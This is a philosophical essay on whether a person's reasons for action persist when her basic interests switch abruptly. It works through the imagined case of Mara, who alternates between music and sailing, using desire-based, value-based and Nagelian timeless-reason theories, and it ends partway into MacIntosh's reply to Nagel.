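# Whether an agent's reasons should stay fixed when its interests change abruptly

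## The question and the terms it needs

A reason for action, as moral philosophers usually understand it, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Many philosophers hold that a person's reasons depend on what she wants or cares about, while others hold that they depend on what is worth doing or having, whether or not she wants it. The disagreement matters when people's concerns change, because if reasons depend on concerns, a person who stops caring about something may lose her reasons to pursue it. This is harder to accept when the change is sudden and she cannot explain it.

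Mara is an imaginary example of such a person. For days or weeks at a time she cares about music: she practises the piano, reads scores and plans which pieces to learn next. Then she suddenly loses interest and cares about sailing just as much, until her interest switches back to music. No event sets off the switches, and she cannot predict them. Her memory, beliefs and abilities stay intact throughout. On a sailing day she remembers how much the piano mattered to her the week before, and she could still play it well, but she doesn't want to. She has enough money for only one course, either in piano or in sailing. Each course runs for several months, and neither is refundable.

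Does Mara have one set of reasons throughout, or two that alternate with her interests? Both answers are odd in some way. If there is one set, its source is unclear, since she has neither interest throughout her life. If there are two, a reason to pay for the piano course can exist on Friday and be gone on Saturday, although nothing about pianos, boats or her bank balance has changed.

### Reasons and motives

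The question concerns normative reasons, which favour an action whether or not they move anyone to do it. A motivating reason is one for which a person acts. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce the tax.

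The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, gives an example in which a person has a motivating reason without a matching normative reason, and the reverse. A hotel guest jumps into the canal because he falsely believes that the building is on fire. His belief gives him a motivating reason to jump, but he has no normative reason to do so. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he also has a normative reason to stay where he is, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know of it.

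Mara's motivating reasons alternate, since nothing about the piano moves her on a sailing day. To conclude that her normative reasons alternate too, we would have to assume that normative reasons depend on present motivation, and theories of reasons disagree about that. Parfit distinguishes what a person has reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for her to do, which depends on her beliefs. The two can diverge only where she is ignorant or mistaken. We can set this distinction aside by assuming that Mara knows all the relevant facts about both courses and about her own history of switching, so that neither side can attribute the puzzle to missing information.

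A reason also differs from a verdict about what to do. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. When the embarrassment matters more, the speaker ought to keep quiet, but the joke's being funny still counts in favor of telling it. Similarly, perhaps Mara ought to pay for the piano course on a music day and for the sailing course on a sailing day. Her reason for the piano course might still exist on the sailing day and be outweighed. So a change in what she ought to do may reflect a change in which reasons she has, or only in how much each of them weighs.

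### Interests and welfare

In Mara's case, "interest" means a motivational state, such as a desire, a concern or a project. The word can also mean a person's good, as in philosophical discussions of self-interest. According to *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest*, many people regard self-interest as an important source of reasons for action, or even the only one. "Welfare" is a clearer word for a person's good. Sleep and dental treatment serve Mara's welfare in both phases, whatever she cares about at the time.

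The two are still connected. Parfit points out that having a desire can make its fulfilment pleasant, or its frustration distressing or distracting. An hour at the piano may therefore do more for Mara's welfare on a music day than on a sailing day. Someone who thinks that only welfare gives reasons could agree that her reasons shift somewhat, while denying that her interests as such supply them.

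Outward behaviour alone is not enough to establish that an interest has gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a person with a desire tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, find the thought of it pleasant, and notice her mind returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes the state a desire. On the most widely held view, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories centre on pleasure, attention, learning or the good. In Mara's case all the ordinary signs change together, so on most of these theories she gains one desire and loses another.

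The exception is the theory that desiring something is the same as believing it good. If that is right, Mara's desires cannot switch while her beliefs stay intact, and the case as described is impossible. Defenders of the theory have to redescribe her shifts as changes of opinion, and would then want to know what evidence, if any, prompted them. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid this result with a variant on which a desire is an appearance of goodness, closer to perception than to belief. Mara could then still believe that music is good on days when it no longer appears good to her.

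### How interests change

Some changes of interest result only from new information. If Mara learned that the piano teacher had resigned, she might stop wanting to take that course while caring about music as much as before. In an informed change like this one, a person loses interest in a means because the facts about it have changed. A basic change alters an interest that doesn't rest on any other interest. Philosophers and decision theorists who study preference change make a similar distinction between derived and fundamental preferences.

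News can set off a change in values without making it an informed change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) suggests two ways a diagnosis of serious illness might alter someone's values. The news may jolt her, or the illness may let her see society from outside the norm of health on which much of it rests. In the second case she has learned something that bears on what she values. A jolt only causes the change, which may be as basic as one with no apparent cause.

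Pettigrew sorts changes of value by speed, duration and origin. His five examples appear below, with Mara added.

| Change | Speed | Duration | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving across the political spectrum with age | gradual | lasting | no specific cause |
| New values after a diagnosis of serious illness | abrupt | lasting | outside event |
| Valuing family more after becoming a parent | abrupt | lasting | own choice |
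| Growing more conformist after joining the police | gradual | lasting | own choice |
| Wanting to stay on social media after logging on | abrupt | short-lived | own choice |
| Mara's switches between music and sailing | abrupt | short-lived, recurring | no specific cause |

None of the five cases has Mara's combination. The closest is the social media case, a standard example of temptation. At one o'clock the worker would most like to spend five minutes online, then none, then half an hour. Once he has logged on, he most wants the half hour, then the five minutes, then never to have logged on. His first ranking returns when he logs off. Pettigrew observes that people are more willing to favour the earlier preferences in such cases than when a change lasts, and suggests this may be because the tempted preferences are brief and tied to one situation. Mara's phases of music and sailing are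 alike in length and arise in the same circumstances, so neither looks like an interruption of the other, and her case offers no similar reason to favour either set of preferences.

Mara's shifts also differ from the life-changing decisions that philosophers have studied most. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* uses its title word for a choice that a person knows will transform her beliefs and values and cannot be undone. A convert changes just as deeply but feels that she has no alternative, and typically comes to condemn the life she has left. Ullmann-Margalit sets aside turning points that come from outside, such as an accident or a death in the family. Mara doesn't choose her shifts, and her old interest always returns. She doesn't need to think badly of it in the meantime. On a sailing day, she can regard her piano practice much as she might regard a friend's hobby.

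Choosing a change does not by itself settle which interests should govern the choice. *Big Decisions* (2006), by the same author, describes a man who put off having children because fatherhood had made his friends boring. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. He had not wanted the preferences he would acquire, but he seems to have approved of them once he had them. In his case, as in Mara's, the outcome looks bad judged by the interests of one period and good judged by those of another. But he could see the change coming and decide whether to let it happen.

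An erratic shift is a sudden change of basic interests that follows no pattern and comes from neither new information nor reflection. The agent does not choose it. It need not reverse, though Mara's shifts do. Her phases are the periods between shifts, during which her basic interests stay the same.

### Two readings of "fixed"

The claim that Mara's reasons stay fixed may mean that a single principle governs them in every phase. It may also mean that particular reasons last, so that whatever favours paying for the piano course on a music day still favours it on a sailing day. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

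Suppose Mara has a reason to do something if and only if it serves the interests she has at the time. Her interest is music on Friday and sailing on Saturday. On Friday, she has a reason to pay for the piano course. On Saturday, she no longer has that reason, because paying for the piano course would not serve her current interest, but she now has a reason to pay for the sailing course. The same principle holds without exception on both days, and her reasons change because her interest does.

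The words "only if" exclude reasons that do not depend on a present interest. If serving a present interest were enough for a reason but not required for one, some other reason might still favour the piano course on Saturday. Particular reasons can also persist under other constant principles. Suppose that Mara has reason to serve every interest she will ever have, and that she can expect her interest in music to return before the course ends. Then on both days she has a reason to take the course. A constant principle alone therefore does not settle whether she has one lasting set of particular reasons.

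The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the relation between a fact, an agent and an action that makes the fact a reason may also involve a time and circumstances. A reason that Mara has on Friday may be a reason to do something in June, so the date on which she has the reason can differ from the date of the act. The question is whether she still has that reason on Saturday, when the act in view is the same and only her interests have changed. If the piano school closed on Friday night, she would lose her reason to enrol on almost any theory, regardless of her shift of interest.

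A constant principle also differs from a constant interest. Pettigrew describes someone who at twenty prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train and at ninety prefers the train. One might say that her preferences never changed, because she has always preferred whatever gives her the most physical pleasure, and the ageing of her body has altered what that is. Pettigrew discusses the proposal that all apparent changes of preference are like this, which he associates with the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, among others. He doubts that it applies to someone who prefers a childless life until she adopts and then prefers being a parent, because it is hard to name an underlying preference that stays the same. If Mara had a steady desire for absorbing activity, which music satisfied one week and sailing the next, her basic interests would not have changed and her shifts would not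 be erratic. The case supposes that she has no such desire. The principle that she should serve her present interests could still be true of her, since its truth does not require her to want to follow it.

Some disputes about Mara are therefore verbal. Suppose one observer says that her reasons have never changed, because she has always had reason to do what serves her current interests, and another says that they change every few weeks. If both think that nothing counts in favour of the piano course on a sailing day, they agree about her reasons and differ only over what "the same reasons" means. If the first thinks that something still counts in favour of the course that day, they disagree about her reasons.

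Most of the philosophical dispute is of this real kind. *Prudence and the reasons of rational persons* (2001) contrasts Hume's view, that the desires a person has when acting determine whether the action is rational, with Thomas Nagel's claim that real reasons must be timeless. For Mara, the question is how much of her reason to learn the piano remains on a sailing day. The answer depends on what reasons rest on and whether past and future interests contribute to them. It may also depend on how far she is the same agent from one phase to the next, or on whether an agent needs some stability of interest to have reasons at all. None of this yet tells her how to spend the money. A theory of choice has to say which phase's interests set the standard, or how to combine them, as Pettigrew does by giving weight to past, present and future selves. A further question is whether Mara would have any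 reason, on a music day, to take a drug that would stop sailing from ever displacing music again.

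## What reasons rest on, and which shifts reach it

### Present desires

On the simplest form of desire theory, Mara has a reason to do something if and only if it serves her present interests. Her reason to pay for the piano course therefore lasts only as long as her interest in music. Parfit states a version of this theory to reject it, and it conflicts with Nagel's view that reasons are timeless. Even supporters of desire theories admit that this form is flawed, since people sometimes want things only because they have their facts wrong.

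In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Donald Hubin describes Gil, who wants the attention of a woman who likes muscular men. Gil sees a body-building course advertised in a comic book and wants to buy it because he believes it will give him muscles, but the course doesn't work. If every desire gave a reason, he would have a reason to send off his money, yet nobody who knew the facts would advise him to. Hubin, who himself defends a desire theory of reasons, answers that only basic desires, which rest on no others, give reasons. On this view, Gil has a reason to do whatever would win the woman's attention, but buying the course wouldn't.

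So Mara can lose her desire to take the piano course without losing her reason to take it. If a false rumour about the teacher puts her off on a music day, the course would still serve her interest in music. An erratic shift removes the basic interest itself, so she also loses the reasons that rested on it. If the shift were only partial and left her with a faint wish to play, her reason would weaken but not disappear, since on most desire theories a reason is as strong as the desire it rests on.

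### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams gave the best-known account that ties an agent's reasons to her motivations without tying them to what she wants at the moment. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motivations. He called these her motivational set, which includes her desires, dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects. Reasons she can reach from this set are internal. An external reason would apply to her whatever the set contained, and Williams doubted that there are any.

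David Sobel's *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017) summarises the argument that what a person would desire after proper deliberation limits what she has reason to do. It assumes that a reason must be capable of motivating the person who has it, at least after proper deliberation, and that only desires can motivate. Sobel defends a desire theory but advises against using this argument for it, because he thinks that some reasons need not be capable of motivating anyone, even after proper deliberation.

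Sound deliberation corrects mistakes of fact. If a man wants the drink in front of him because he thinks it is gin and tonic, but it is petrol and tonic, he has no reason to drink it. For Williams, deliberation includes checking facts and choosing means, but also working out how to fit several aims together, deciding what would count as achieving a vague aim, and imagining what something would be like. A person may gain or lose desires as she deliberates.

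On this account, a shift changes Mara's reasons only as far as it changes her motivational set. If she has agreed to accompany a friend at a concert, and her loyalty to him outlasts her interest in music, she still has a reason to practise on a sailing day, though a different and weaker one than before. Reflection might also reverse a shift it did not cause. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, interprets Williams's point about imagination as a requirement of coherence: someone who is pleased to imagine a thing for its own sake should also be disposed to bring it about. If vividly imagining a sonata would make Mara want to play again, then on Williams's account she already has a reason to play. But in this case, the thought of the piano does not appeal to her on a sailing day, so her reason to pay for the piano course has probably gone.

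Hubin distrusts this use of imagination. He describes someone who loves the taste of tripe but would never want it again if she became vividly aware of where it comes from. Her reaction would be mere squeamishness, and it seems wrong to conclude that she has no reason to eat tripe now. Imagined deliberation can destroy desires that give reasons and create others that don't. If a vivid enough image of a concert hall would make Mara want to play, that may show only how images affect her, not that she has had a reason all along.

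Sobel allows desire theorists some idealisation, on two conditions. The procedure must not assume that some things are worthier of desire than others, and it must plausibly reveal what the agent really cares about. A rule that counted only the desires she has on Tuesdays would meet the first condition but fail the second. The same objection applies to the claim that Mara's reasons stay fixed because music is her true interest and the sailing phases don't count. Her music and sailing phases are so alike that favouring music would need some further fact about her to justify it.

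### Disowned desires, whims and interests that last a day

People sometimes have desires they do not regard as their own, such as an unwilling addict's craving for a drug or a puritanical preacher's lust. Hubin calls these alien desires and thinks they are the most serious problem for the desire theory. A defender of the theory can say that the addict's craving gives him a reason to take the drug, but that his other reasons outweigh it. Hubin accepts that kind of answer in easier cases, such as the passing thought of stepping off a cliff, but finds it less plausible when the desire is strong, persistent and opposed to the values a person has built his life on. He thinks it truer to say that the craving gives the addict no reason at all.

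One way to get this result is to say that only an agent's values give reasons. Hubin does not define values, but he describes them as relatively enduring, relatively stable when the agent reflects on them, and central enough to explain many of her other attitudes. But if only values give reasons, innocent whims give none. A man walking home in the rain from a formal occasion has a sudden urge to take off his shoes and splash through the puddles. Doing so would have almost no downside, and he seems to have a reason to do it. Hubin thinks the urge gives him a reason by itself, without any appeal to a value such as spontaneity. He also mentions his brother-in-law's plan to play golf in every county in Illinois, which is too settled to be a whim but need not express a value.

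Hubin's solution is to let values rule out some desires as well as provide reasons. An agent has reason to do what would satisfy any of her desires or values, provided that the desire does not conflict with her values. The desire involving puddles passes this test, and the addict's craving fails it. A desire that fails gives her no reason at all, not even one that her other reasons outweigh.

Suppose Mara's phases last only a day. Then neither music nor sailing is likely to be one of her values. If only values gave reasons, neither interest would give her a reason to do anything, even while it lasted. On Hubin's solution, each interest gives her a reason while it lasts, unless it conflicts with something she values. If she has cared for years about protecting wild animals and wakes up one morning with a passion for trophy hunting, the passion gives her no reason to hunt. But a day's passion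 for sailing gives her a reason to accept a friend's offer of an afternoon on his boat. Whether it also gives her a reason to pay for a months-long sailing course depends partly on what she wants that day. The course hardly helps if she wants to be on the water that afternoon, but it does help if she wants to be a competent sailor by the summer, even though that desire will be gone by the first lesson. It also depends on the cost, because Hubin allows that a whim that is expensive to satisfy may give no reason.

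Hubin does not require interests to be stable in order to give reasons. He says that for a creature that has desires but no values, every desire grounds a reason. Some philosophers would say instead that interests as unstable as these give no reasons at all.

Mara's real phases last for days or weeks, which makes them harder to classify. During a music phase, music is central to what she thinks and does, and she would probably endorse it on reflection, but it does not last long. If music counts as a value only during that phase, her reasons alternate as they would on the simple theory. If it remains one of her values while sailing absorbs her, she has two values that compete for the same money, and Hubin admits that he has not worked out what to say when values conflict. He also suggests that people can, within limits, choose which of their concerns to treat as values. Mara might adopt the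 value of finishing what she starts. If that value survived her shifts, a sudden wish to abandon the piano course halfway would conflict with it and would give her no reason to stop. This value would not determine which course she chose, but it would preserve some of her reasons once she had chosen.

### Lasting desires and momentary motivation

What moves someone can change while her desires stay the same. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Neil Sinhababu (2011) distinguishes the lasting strength of a desire from its motivational force at a particular moment. He needs the distinction to answer Christine Korsgaard's objection that if people always do what they most want, and doing so is always rational, then nobody can act irrationally. But people plainly can. Korsgaard's example is Howard, who is in his thirties and will die by fifty unless he has a course of injections now.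 He agrees that a long life matters more than avoiding the needle, but he refuses the injections because they horrify him.

Sinhababu explains Howard's refusal with an idea from Hume. People imagine what is near more vividly than what is distant, and vivid images amplify the force of a desire without altering its underlying strength. Howard pictures the needle clearly and his sixtieth birthday hardly at all. He acts on the force of his desires at that moment, but the rational choice depends on their lasting strength. Similarly, someone trying to give up smoking may give in to the urge in a smoky bar, but he has no more reason to smoke there than he has while out jogging.

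If Mara's shifts were like this, they would not change her reasons. Suppose she walks past the harbour, sees the boats going out, and can think of nothing else all day. Her desire for music may be as strong as ever, while the sight of the boats has stirred up a weaker desire to sail. It would then be irrational for her to spend the money on sailing, because her reasons have not changed. The original case rules out a trigger as obvious as the harbour, but vivid images can also come to mind unprompted, so the absence of an outside event does not prove that her lasting desires have changed.

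Sinhababu's account offers a way to tell, because it infers the lasting strength of a desire from what would move a person across many situations. News of how to meet an old friend would move him a good deal, news of where to buy chewing gum less, and news of where to get Styrofoam not at all. These differences persist while particular beliefs and images come and go. So the test for Mara is to hold her beliefs constant, make the images equally vivid, and see which preference remains. On a sailing day, we could take her somewhere with neither a boat nor a piano in sight, describe both courses in the same dull terms, and ask her to choose. We could then mention that the piano school has halved its fees. If her preference for music returns, the desire was there all the time and only the force of its rival had risen. If she still prefers sailing in one setting after another and the discount doesn't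 interest her, her desires have changed. Her precautions are further evidence. The smoker avoids smoky places because he knows what they do to him. Similarly, if Mara decides to avoid the harbour in a calm moment during a sailing phase, she probably still wants music more.

The test can miss a desire, since Sinhababu notes that depression may keep someone from acting on even her strongest one, so a failure to respond does not prove that the desire is absent. The test may also create the desire it was meant to detect if the examiner describes the piano course too well.

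A defender of fixed reasons might also object that someone can fail the test and still have the desire, since people keep their desires while they sleep. In Sinhababu's example, Aisling wants Ireland to be free more than she wants money, even in a dreamless sleep. Perhaps Mara's desire for music persists through her sailing phases in the same way. But Aisling would respond to news about Ireland as soon as she was awake and paying attention, whereas Mara is awake and paying attention on a sailing day and still doesn't respond to news about music. To count her desire as present anyway, we would have to say that people keep any desire that is going to return, and then hardly any recurring loss of interest would be a loss of desire.

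### The desires of an idealised agent

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and her desires form a maximally coherent and unified set. This idealised self is an adviser, not a model to copy. An idealised Mara might play too well to need lessons, but she could still want the actual Mara to take them.

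This alone would not keep anyone's reasons fixed, because idealised versions of different people might want different things. Smith also claimed that every possible agent whose desires survived reasoned criticism would have the same desires. Agreement among everyone alive was not enough for him, because it could be an accident. If everyone who exists wanted only for there to be as much pleasure as possible, other possible people might still have agreed on something else. If Smith's claim is right, Mara in a music phase and Mara in a sailing phase have advisers with identical desires, and no erratic shift can alter the standard that determines her reasons.

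Even with convergence, Mara's reason to choose the piano could come and go, though her moral reasons would stay fixed. Smith wanted convergence mainly to show that moral reasons apply to everyone. Outside morality, he thought the shared desires would be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. Mara's adviser would then give constant but general advice, which favours the piano on a music day and sailing on a sailing day.

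The main objection is that nothing seems to guarantee convergence. Two people can each have coherent, unified desires and want quite different things, and so can one person on two different days. Smith now accepts that his original argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each carefully considered and rejected the other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. To say which of them reasons ideally, we would already have to know which things are desirable, but the agreement of ideal reasoners was meant to establish that. Sobel also doubts convergence, because immoral conduct looks mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent.

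In later work, Smith starts from what it is to be an agent. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), he borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing carry their own standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught. A good agent knows the world she lives in and satisfies her desires in it, and an ideal one does so reliably across a wide range of circumstances. If an ideal agent could have any desires at all, she might want something to happen next year whether or not she will want it then, and lay traps for her future self in case she changes her mind. Her success today would undermine her success later. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have a strong desire not to interfere with anyone's ability to acquire knowledge and satisfy desires, and another to help ensure that people have those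 abilities. He includes other people because he thinks an agent's relation to her own later desires is much like her relation to theirs. Since every ideal agent has these two desires, everyone has reasons to help and not to interfere.

In 2013 he argued that these desires make an ideal agent's psychology more coherent. In 2024 he argued that they make her more reliable at doing what she has reason to do, because she depends less on her earlier and later desires happening to fit together. He also gave up the claim that all reasons must rest on shared desires. Reasons unconnected with morality depend on whatever a person finds herself wanting, and even ideal agents may live very differently at different times.

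Under the revised theory, Mara therefore has one reason that lasts through every phase, a reason not to sabotage herself. On a music day she has a reason not to burn her sailing charts, however little she cares about them. Her reason to take the piano course still depends on her interest in music. It is less clear whether she interferes with her later self if she spends all the money on that course, and Smith concedes that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons vague.

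A critic can accept that there are standards for being a good agent and still ask why they give anyone reasons. The standards for being a good burglar, for example, give nobody a reason to burgle. Smith would answer that burglary is optional, whereas anyone who reflects on what to do is already an agent. But it doesn't obviously follow that she has reason to become a better one. Smith recognises that a defender of Hume can also object to an earlier step in the argument, by saying that an ideal agent may have conflicting desires. He answers that we should prefer an account on which an ideal agent is more unified, but this will not persuade someone who sees no fault in Mara's changing from week to week.

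### What is worth doing

On Parfit's theory, desires give no reasons. When what someone wants is worth achieving, the facts that make it worth achieving give her a reason to want it and a reason to pursue it. She would have the reason to pursue it even if she didn't want it. So a shift in Mara's interests doesn't by itself change what she has reason to do.

A shift can still weaken her reason to practise today, because she will enjoy an hour at the piano less. Parfit observes that many games are enjoyable only if one independently wants to win, and playing the piano may be similar. A desire theorist would agree that her reason is weaker, but would attribute this to the lost desire rather than the reduced enjoyment.

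The two theories disagree about the piano course itself. Its value depends on how much she will enjoy and learn over all the months it lasts. On Friday she can expect to care about music for about half of that time, and on Saturday, after a shift, she can expect nearly the same. So on Parfit's theory her reason to pay for the course is almost exactly as strong on both days, while on the simplest desire theory it is gone by Saturday.

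On Parfit's theory, the kinds of fact that count in favour of an action also stay fixed. Enjoyment counts in every phase, whatever Mara is enjoying. Any feature that makes music worth knowing, apart from the pleasure it gives her, is as much a reason to learn it on a sailing day as on a music day. These features also give her reasons to want to play, and Parfit thinks the deepest disagreement between the theories is over reasons of this kind. A desire theorist can say that Mara has a reason to acquire a desire because having it would serve her other desires, but can't say, as Parfit can, that on a sailing day Mara has a reason to want music for its own sake and fails to respond to it. This failure need not be a mistake, because if sailing is equally worthwhile, she always has equally good reasons for the interest she has and the one she lacks.

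### Can desires give reasons?

In *On What Matters* (2011), which Smith quotes, Parfit also argued that the desire theory leaves reasons without a source. Mara has a reason to practise scales only because scales lead to something else, such as playing sonatas. If she has no reason to want to play sonatas, she seems to have no reason to practise scales. Such a reason gets its force from a further reason, and the chain must begin with some fact that gives her a reason to want something for its own sake.

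As Smith reconstructs him, Hume replies that a reason is something that supports the truth of a claim. Wanting something for its own sake doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, so such a desire can't be true or false, and there can be no reasons for it. A person can still be coherent or incoherent in pursuing what she wants. This reply explains what is wrong with Mara if she longs to play sonatas and refuses to practise, but not why anything counts in favour of her practising. Hubin thinks it is a misunderstanding to demand a further principle on which reasons rest. On his view, a man's urge to splash through puddles gives him a reason to splash, and he needs no reason for having the urge.

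Sobel supports the same conclusion with matters of taste. If someone knows what chocolate and vanilla ice cream are like and likes chocolate better, she has a reason to choose chocolate, and her liking it seems to give her that reason. Parfit would say the reason comes from the pleasure. Sobel replies that theories which leave out the person's attitudes repeatedly have trouble explaining such reasons, because an option of this kind cannot benefit her unless she in some way likes or favours it. Much of Mara's choice between music and sailing looks like a matter of taste, so the desire theory is at its most plausible in her case.

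Desire theory is least plausible in Parfit's example of someone who has no motive to avoid future agony, even after deliberating as well as possible. Suppose Mara enters a phase in which she doesn't care about any pain more than a week away, and her dentist tells her that without treatment she will be in agony next month. On the simplest desire theory, she has no reason to have the treatment now unless it serves some other present desire. On Parfit's theory, she has the same reason as before, because the agony will be just as bad. Sobel agrees that a desire theorist has to deal with such cases, either by showing that the theory gives the intuitive result or by explaining why the intuition is poor evidence. But he denies that they settle whether reasons depend on desires in matters of taste. One can consistently hold that Mara's reason to see the dentist lasts through every phase, and that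 her reason to play the piano comes and goes with her interest in music.

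## Nagel's argument for timeless reasons, and replies to it

If Mara's reasons change with her interests, she can have a reason on Friday to do something she will have a reason to undo on Saturday. On a music day she might sell her sailing gear to buy scores, and on the next sailing day sell the scores at a loss to buy the gear back. On the simplest desire theory, she has a good reason for each sale, even if she knows at the time that she will want to reverse it. Thomas Nagel thought no theory with this consequence could be right. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he discusses prudence, meaning provision for one's own future, before altruism. He thought that if people have a direct reason to consider their own future interests, they have a similar reason to consider the interests of others.

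### The argument in steps

1. On the desire theory, an agent has a reason to do something if and only if it would serve a desire she has when she acts. Expecting to have a desire later gives her no reason by itself.
2. A rational agent can foresee that her desires will change, so that she will want to prevent or undo what she now wants to bring about.
3. So, on the desire theory, she can rationally begin to bring about what she foresees having reason to prevent.
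4. That is absurd.
5. So the desire theory is false, and reasons do not last only as long as desires.
6. An agent's reasons are sure to be free of such conflicts only if whatever gives her a reason at one time also gives her a reason at every other time to promote the same thing.
7. So reasons must be timeless.

Most of the dispute is about premises 2, 4 and 6. Someone who accepts that the conflict is absurd could still reject premise 6, for instance by holding that future desires give reasons now but past ones don't.

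Nagel's positive case for timeless reasons starts from ordinary planning. Rego (2023), in *Altruísmo e Racionalidade Prática na Filosofia de Thomas Nagel*, discusses Nagel's example of someone who will travel to Italy in six weeks and will have a reason to speak Italian when she gets there. If this were what Nagel calls a dated reason, it would support action only once it applied in the present tense, so she would have no reason to study until she arrived. If it is timeless, she has a reason to start now. Nagel's principle is that people have reason to promote whatever they expect to have reason for later, as well as what they already have reason for.

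A reason is timeless because it is general. Nagel held that a reason to do something always covers other acts that would help bring that thing about, whenever they take place. But a timeless reason does not make every moment equally suitable for acting on it. In *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper points out that an act can't come after the end it is meant to promote, and that a timeless reason doesn't explain why someone acts at one moment and not another.

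A desire theorist will say that the traveller studies Italian because she already wants her trip to go well. Nagel had two answers. First, he compared her to a thirsty person at a drinks machine, who has a reason to put in a coin because that is how to get a drink. The thirsty person needs no extra desire to connect the coin with the drink. If thirst led someone to put a coin in a pencil sharpener, adding a desire to put coins in pencil sharpeners would not make this rational. In Nagel's view, a general principle passes reasons from ends to means, and the same principle passes them from the future to the present. Second, he argued that a desire for one's own future good is only one desire among many, and that nothing guarantees it will prevail. He thought this desire would be no better than a whim without the support of the reasons one will have later.

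### The persimmon

Nagel's best-known example is of someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but whose desire will be gone by then. On the desire theory, she has a reason to buy one. Nagel thought acting on such a desire would be plainly irrational. He gives a similar example of a person who now wants to become a policeman on his thirty-fifth birthday, but doesn't expect the desire to last or think he will have any other reason to join the police when the day comes.

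Maslen (2002), in *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*, notes that a Humean can't simply dismiss all present desires about the future, because Humeans use these desires to explain prudence. If the traveller's wish for a good trip gives her a reason to study, it is hard to see why the wish for a persimmon gives no reason to go to the shop. This makes it harder to reply that a desire about the future gives no reason unless it will last.

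Maslen accepts the parallel and defends the simplest desire theory. Maslen argues that this theory, correctly understood, can account for both prudent conduct and other conduct motivated by present desires about the future. A Humean who agrees still has to explain why buying the persimmon seems so foolish. One explanation is that people who want a persimmon usually want other things more, such as not wasting money on fruit they won't eat. The Humean could also point out that people often act on desires they won't have when the time comes. Someone who wants her ashes scattered at sea may pay for it in advance, and few people would call her irrational just because she won't want anything by then.

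This answer is reasonable when little is at stake, but it is harder to accept when the desire is strong and satisfying it will require the agent to give up a great deal later. Suppose that on a music day Mara badly wants to be giving a recital next June, but there is an even chance that she will care only about sailing by then. On Maslen's view, she has a reason to book the hall, and the possibility that she won't want to play does not weaken it. For Nagel, it matters whether she will have any reason in June to give the recital.

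### Seeing oneself as one person over time

Nagel also tried to explain what goes wrong when someone recognises only dated reasons. Mara can make the tensed judgement "I have a reason to practise now" only while the reason applies. Nagel argued that this implies a tenseless judgement, that there is a reason for Mara to practise on that particular Friday. She can make the tenseless judgement on any day, from a standpoint neutral between times. A person can take up that standpoint if she sees herself as a single person extended through time. If she refuses to, she is dissociated from the rest of her life, and takes an interest in her future only as she might in the affairs of a distant country. According to Piper, she would have no reason to prepare for what is coming or to regret having failed to prepare.

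Piper objects that being the same person later does not imply having the same interests later, since people change their minds about matters of central importance without becoming someone else. And if Mara's future interests did count as present ones because her future self is part of her life, a desire theorist could easily explain her prudence as acting on an interest she already has.

Nagel needs only the claim that Mara's reasons stay the same, which is weaker than the claim that her interests do. But the tenseless judgement doesn't establish even the weaker claim. A desire theorist can agree, on any day, that there is a reason for Mara to practise on Friday because that is when she wants to play, yet deny that this gives her a reason on Saturday to do anything for Friday's ends. Mara can accept that denial without thinking that her Friday self is unreal or belongs to another person.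 To show that she is mistaken, Nagel has to show that seeing herself as one person commits her to sharing the reasons of every part of her life, not just acknowledging them.

### What timelessness gives Mara

If Nagel is right, Mara has the same reasons on music days and sailing days. Suppose she expects to care about music for half of the coming months and sailing for the other half. On either kind of day, she has reason to provide for both the music she will want to play and the sailing she will want to do. She therefore has a lasting reason not to keep selling her gear at a loss every time her interest changes, since doing so serves neither interest well.

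But the piano course and the sailing course each serve one of her interests, and she can pay for only one. Her fixed set contains a reason for each, and the fact that both reasons last does not help her choose. If her music phases were twice as long, we might want to say that she should choose the piano. Timelessness alone does not support that conclusion, which would require a further rule for weighing interests by how long they last, perhaps derived from the temporal neutrality that David Brink defends.

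There is also some doubt about whether a whole life can have reasons. *Prudence and Perdurance* treats a person as made up of parts that exist at different times. Some of these parts want the opposite of what others want, so the desires of the whole are massively inconsistent, and it is hard to see what reasons the whole could have. Mara's Friday part, for example, wants the money spent on the piano, and her Saturday part does not. A supporter of Nagel could answer that her reasons are not inconsistent just because they compete for the same money. She would be in a similar position if she cared about music and sailing at the same time.

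### When values may change

Duncan MacIntosh replies to Nagel in *Prudence and the reasons of rational persons*, mainly by attacking premise 2. He argues that a rational agent's present values limit which values she can acquire later, and that these limits rule out the conflicts Nagel found absurd. By "values" he means whatever an agent prefers, including passing preferences that Hubin would not count as values.

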